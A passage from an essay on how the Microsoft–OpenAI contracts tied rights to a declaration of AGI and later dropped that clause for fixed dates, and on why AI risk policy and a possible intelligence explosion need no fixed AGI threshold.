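That test is far more precise than the charter, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a very popular chatbot, and a general system could earn nothing if its owner never sold it. The test is also less precise than it looks, because it concerns systems *able* to generate the profits, and the parties could have argued about whether a system was able to do so long before the money came in. A gradual spread of AI would have met the test at some point without any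 notable event.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, as well as its rights to confidential research methods if those had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. The decision's effects were limited, however, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

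The clause seems to have lasted only another six months. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concludes from this wording that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it was removed. When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

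Contracts can deal with a vague word the way the law deals with adulthood, by choosing a date or appointing someone to decide. Microsoft and OpenAI tried tying AGI to a sum of money, then leaving the decision to a panel, and finally settled on calendar years. Using fixed dates is probably the best solution for a contract, because both sides know what they have agreed to and neither has an incentive to declare AGI early or deny it for as long as possible.

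Most other decisions about AI do not require deciding whether a system is AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting of American policymakers and security experts, who broadly agreed that the dangers grow as systems become more capable and more autonomous, rather than depending on a single milestone. OpenAI, for example, did not have to decide whether its model Astra was AGI before restricting the model's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users. It restricted them because Astra could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them largely by itself.

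An intelligence explosion does not depend on whether AI counts as AGI either. In the 100-occupation economy, AI research might be among the first desk jobs that AI takes over. A self-improvement loop could then start in year 3, with only about a quarter of all tasks automated and no definition of AGI met. If AI research were instead among the last, AI could do 95 percent of the tasks while people still designed every new system. That AI would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter if "most" means more than half.
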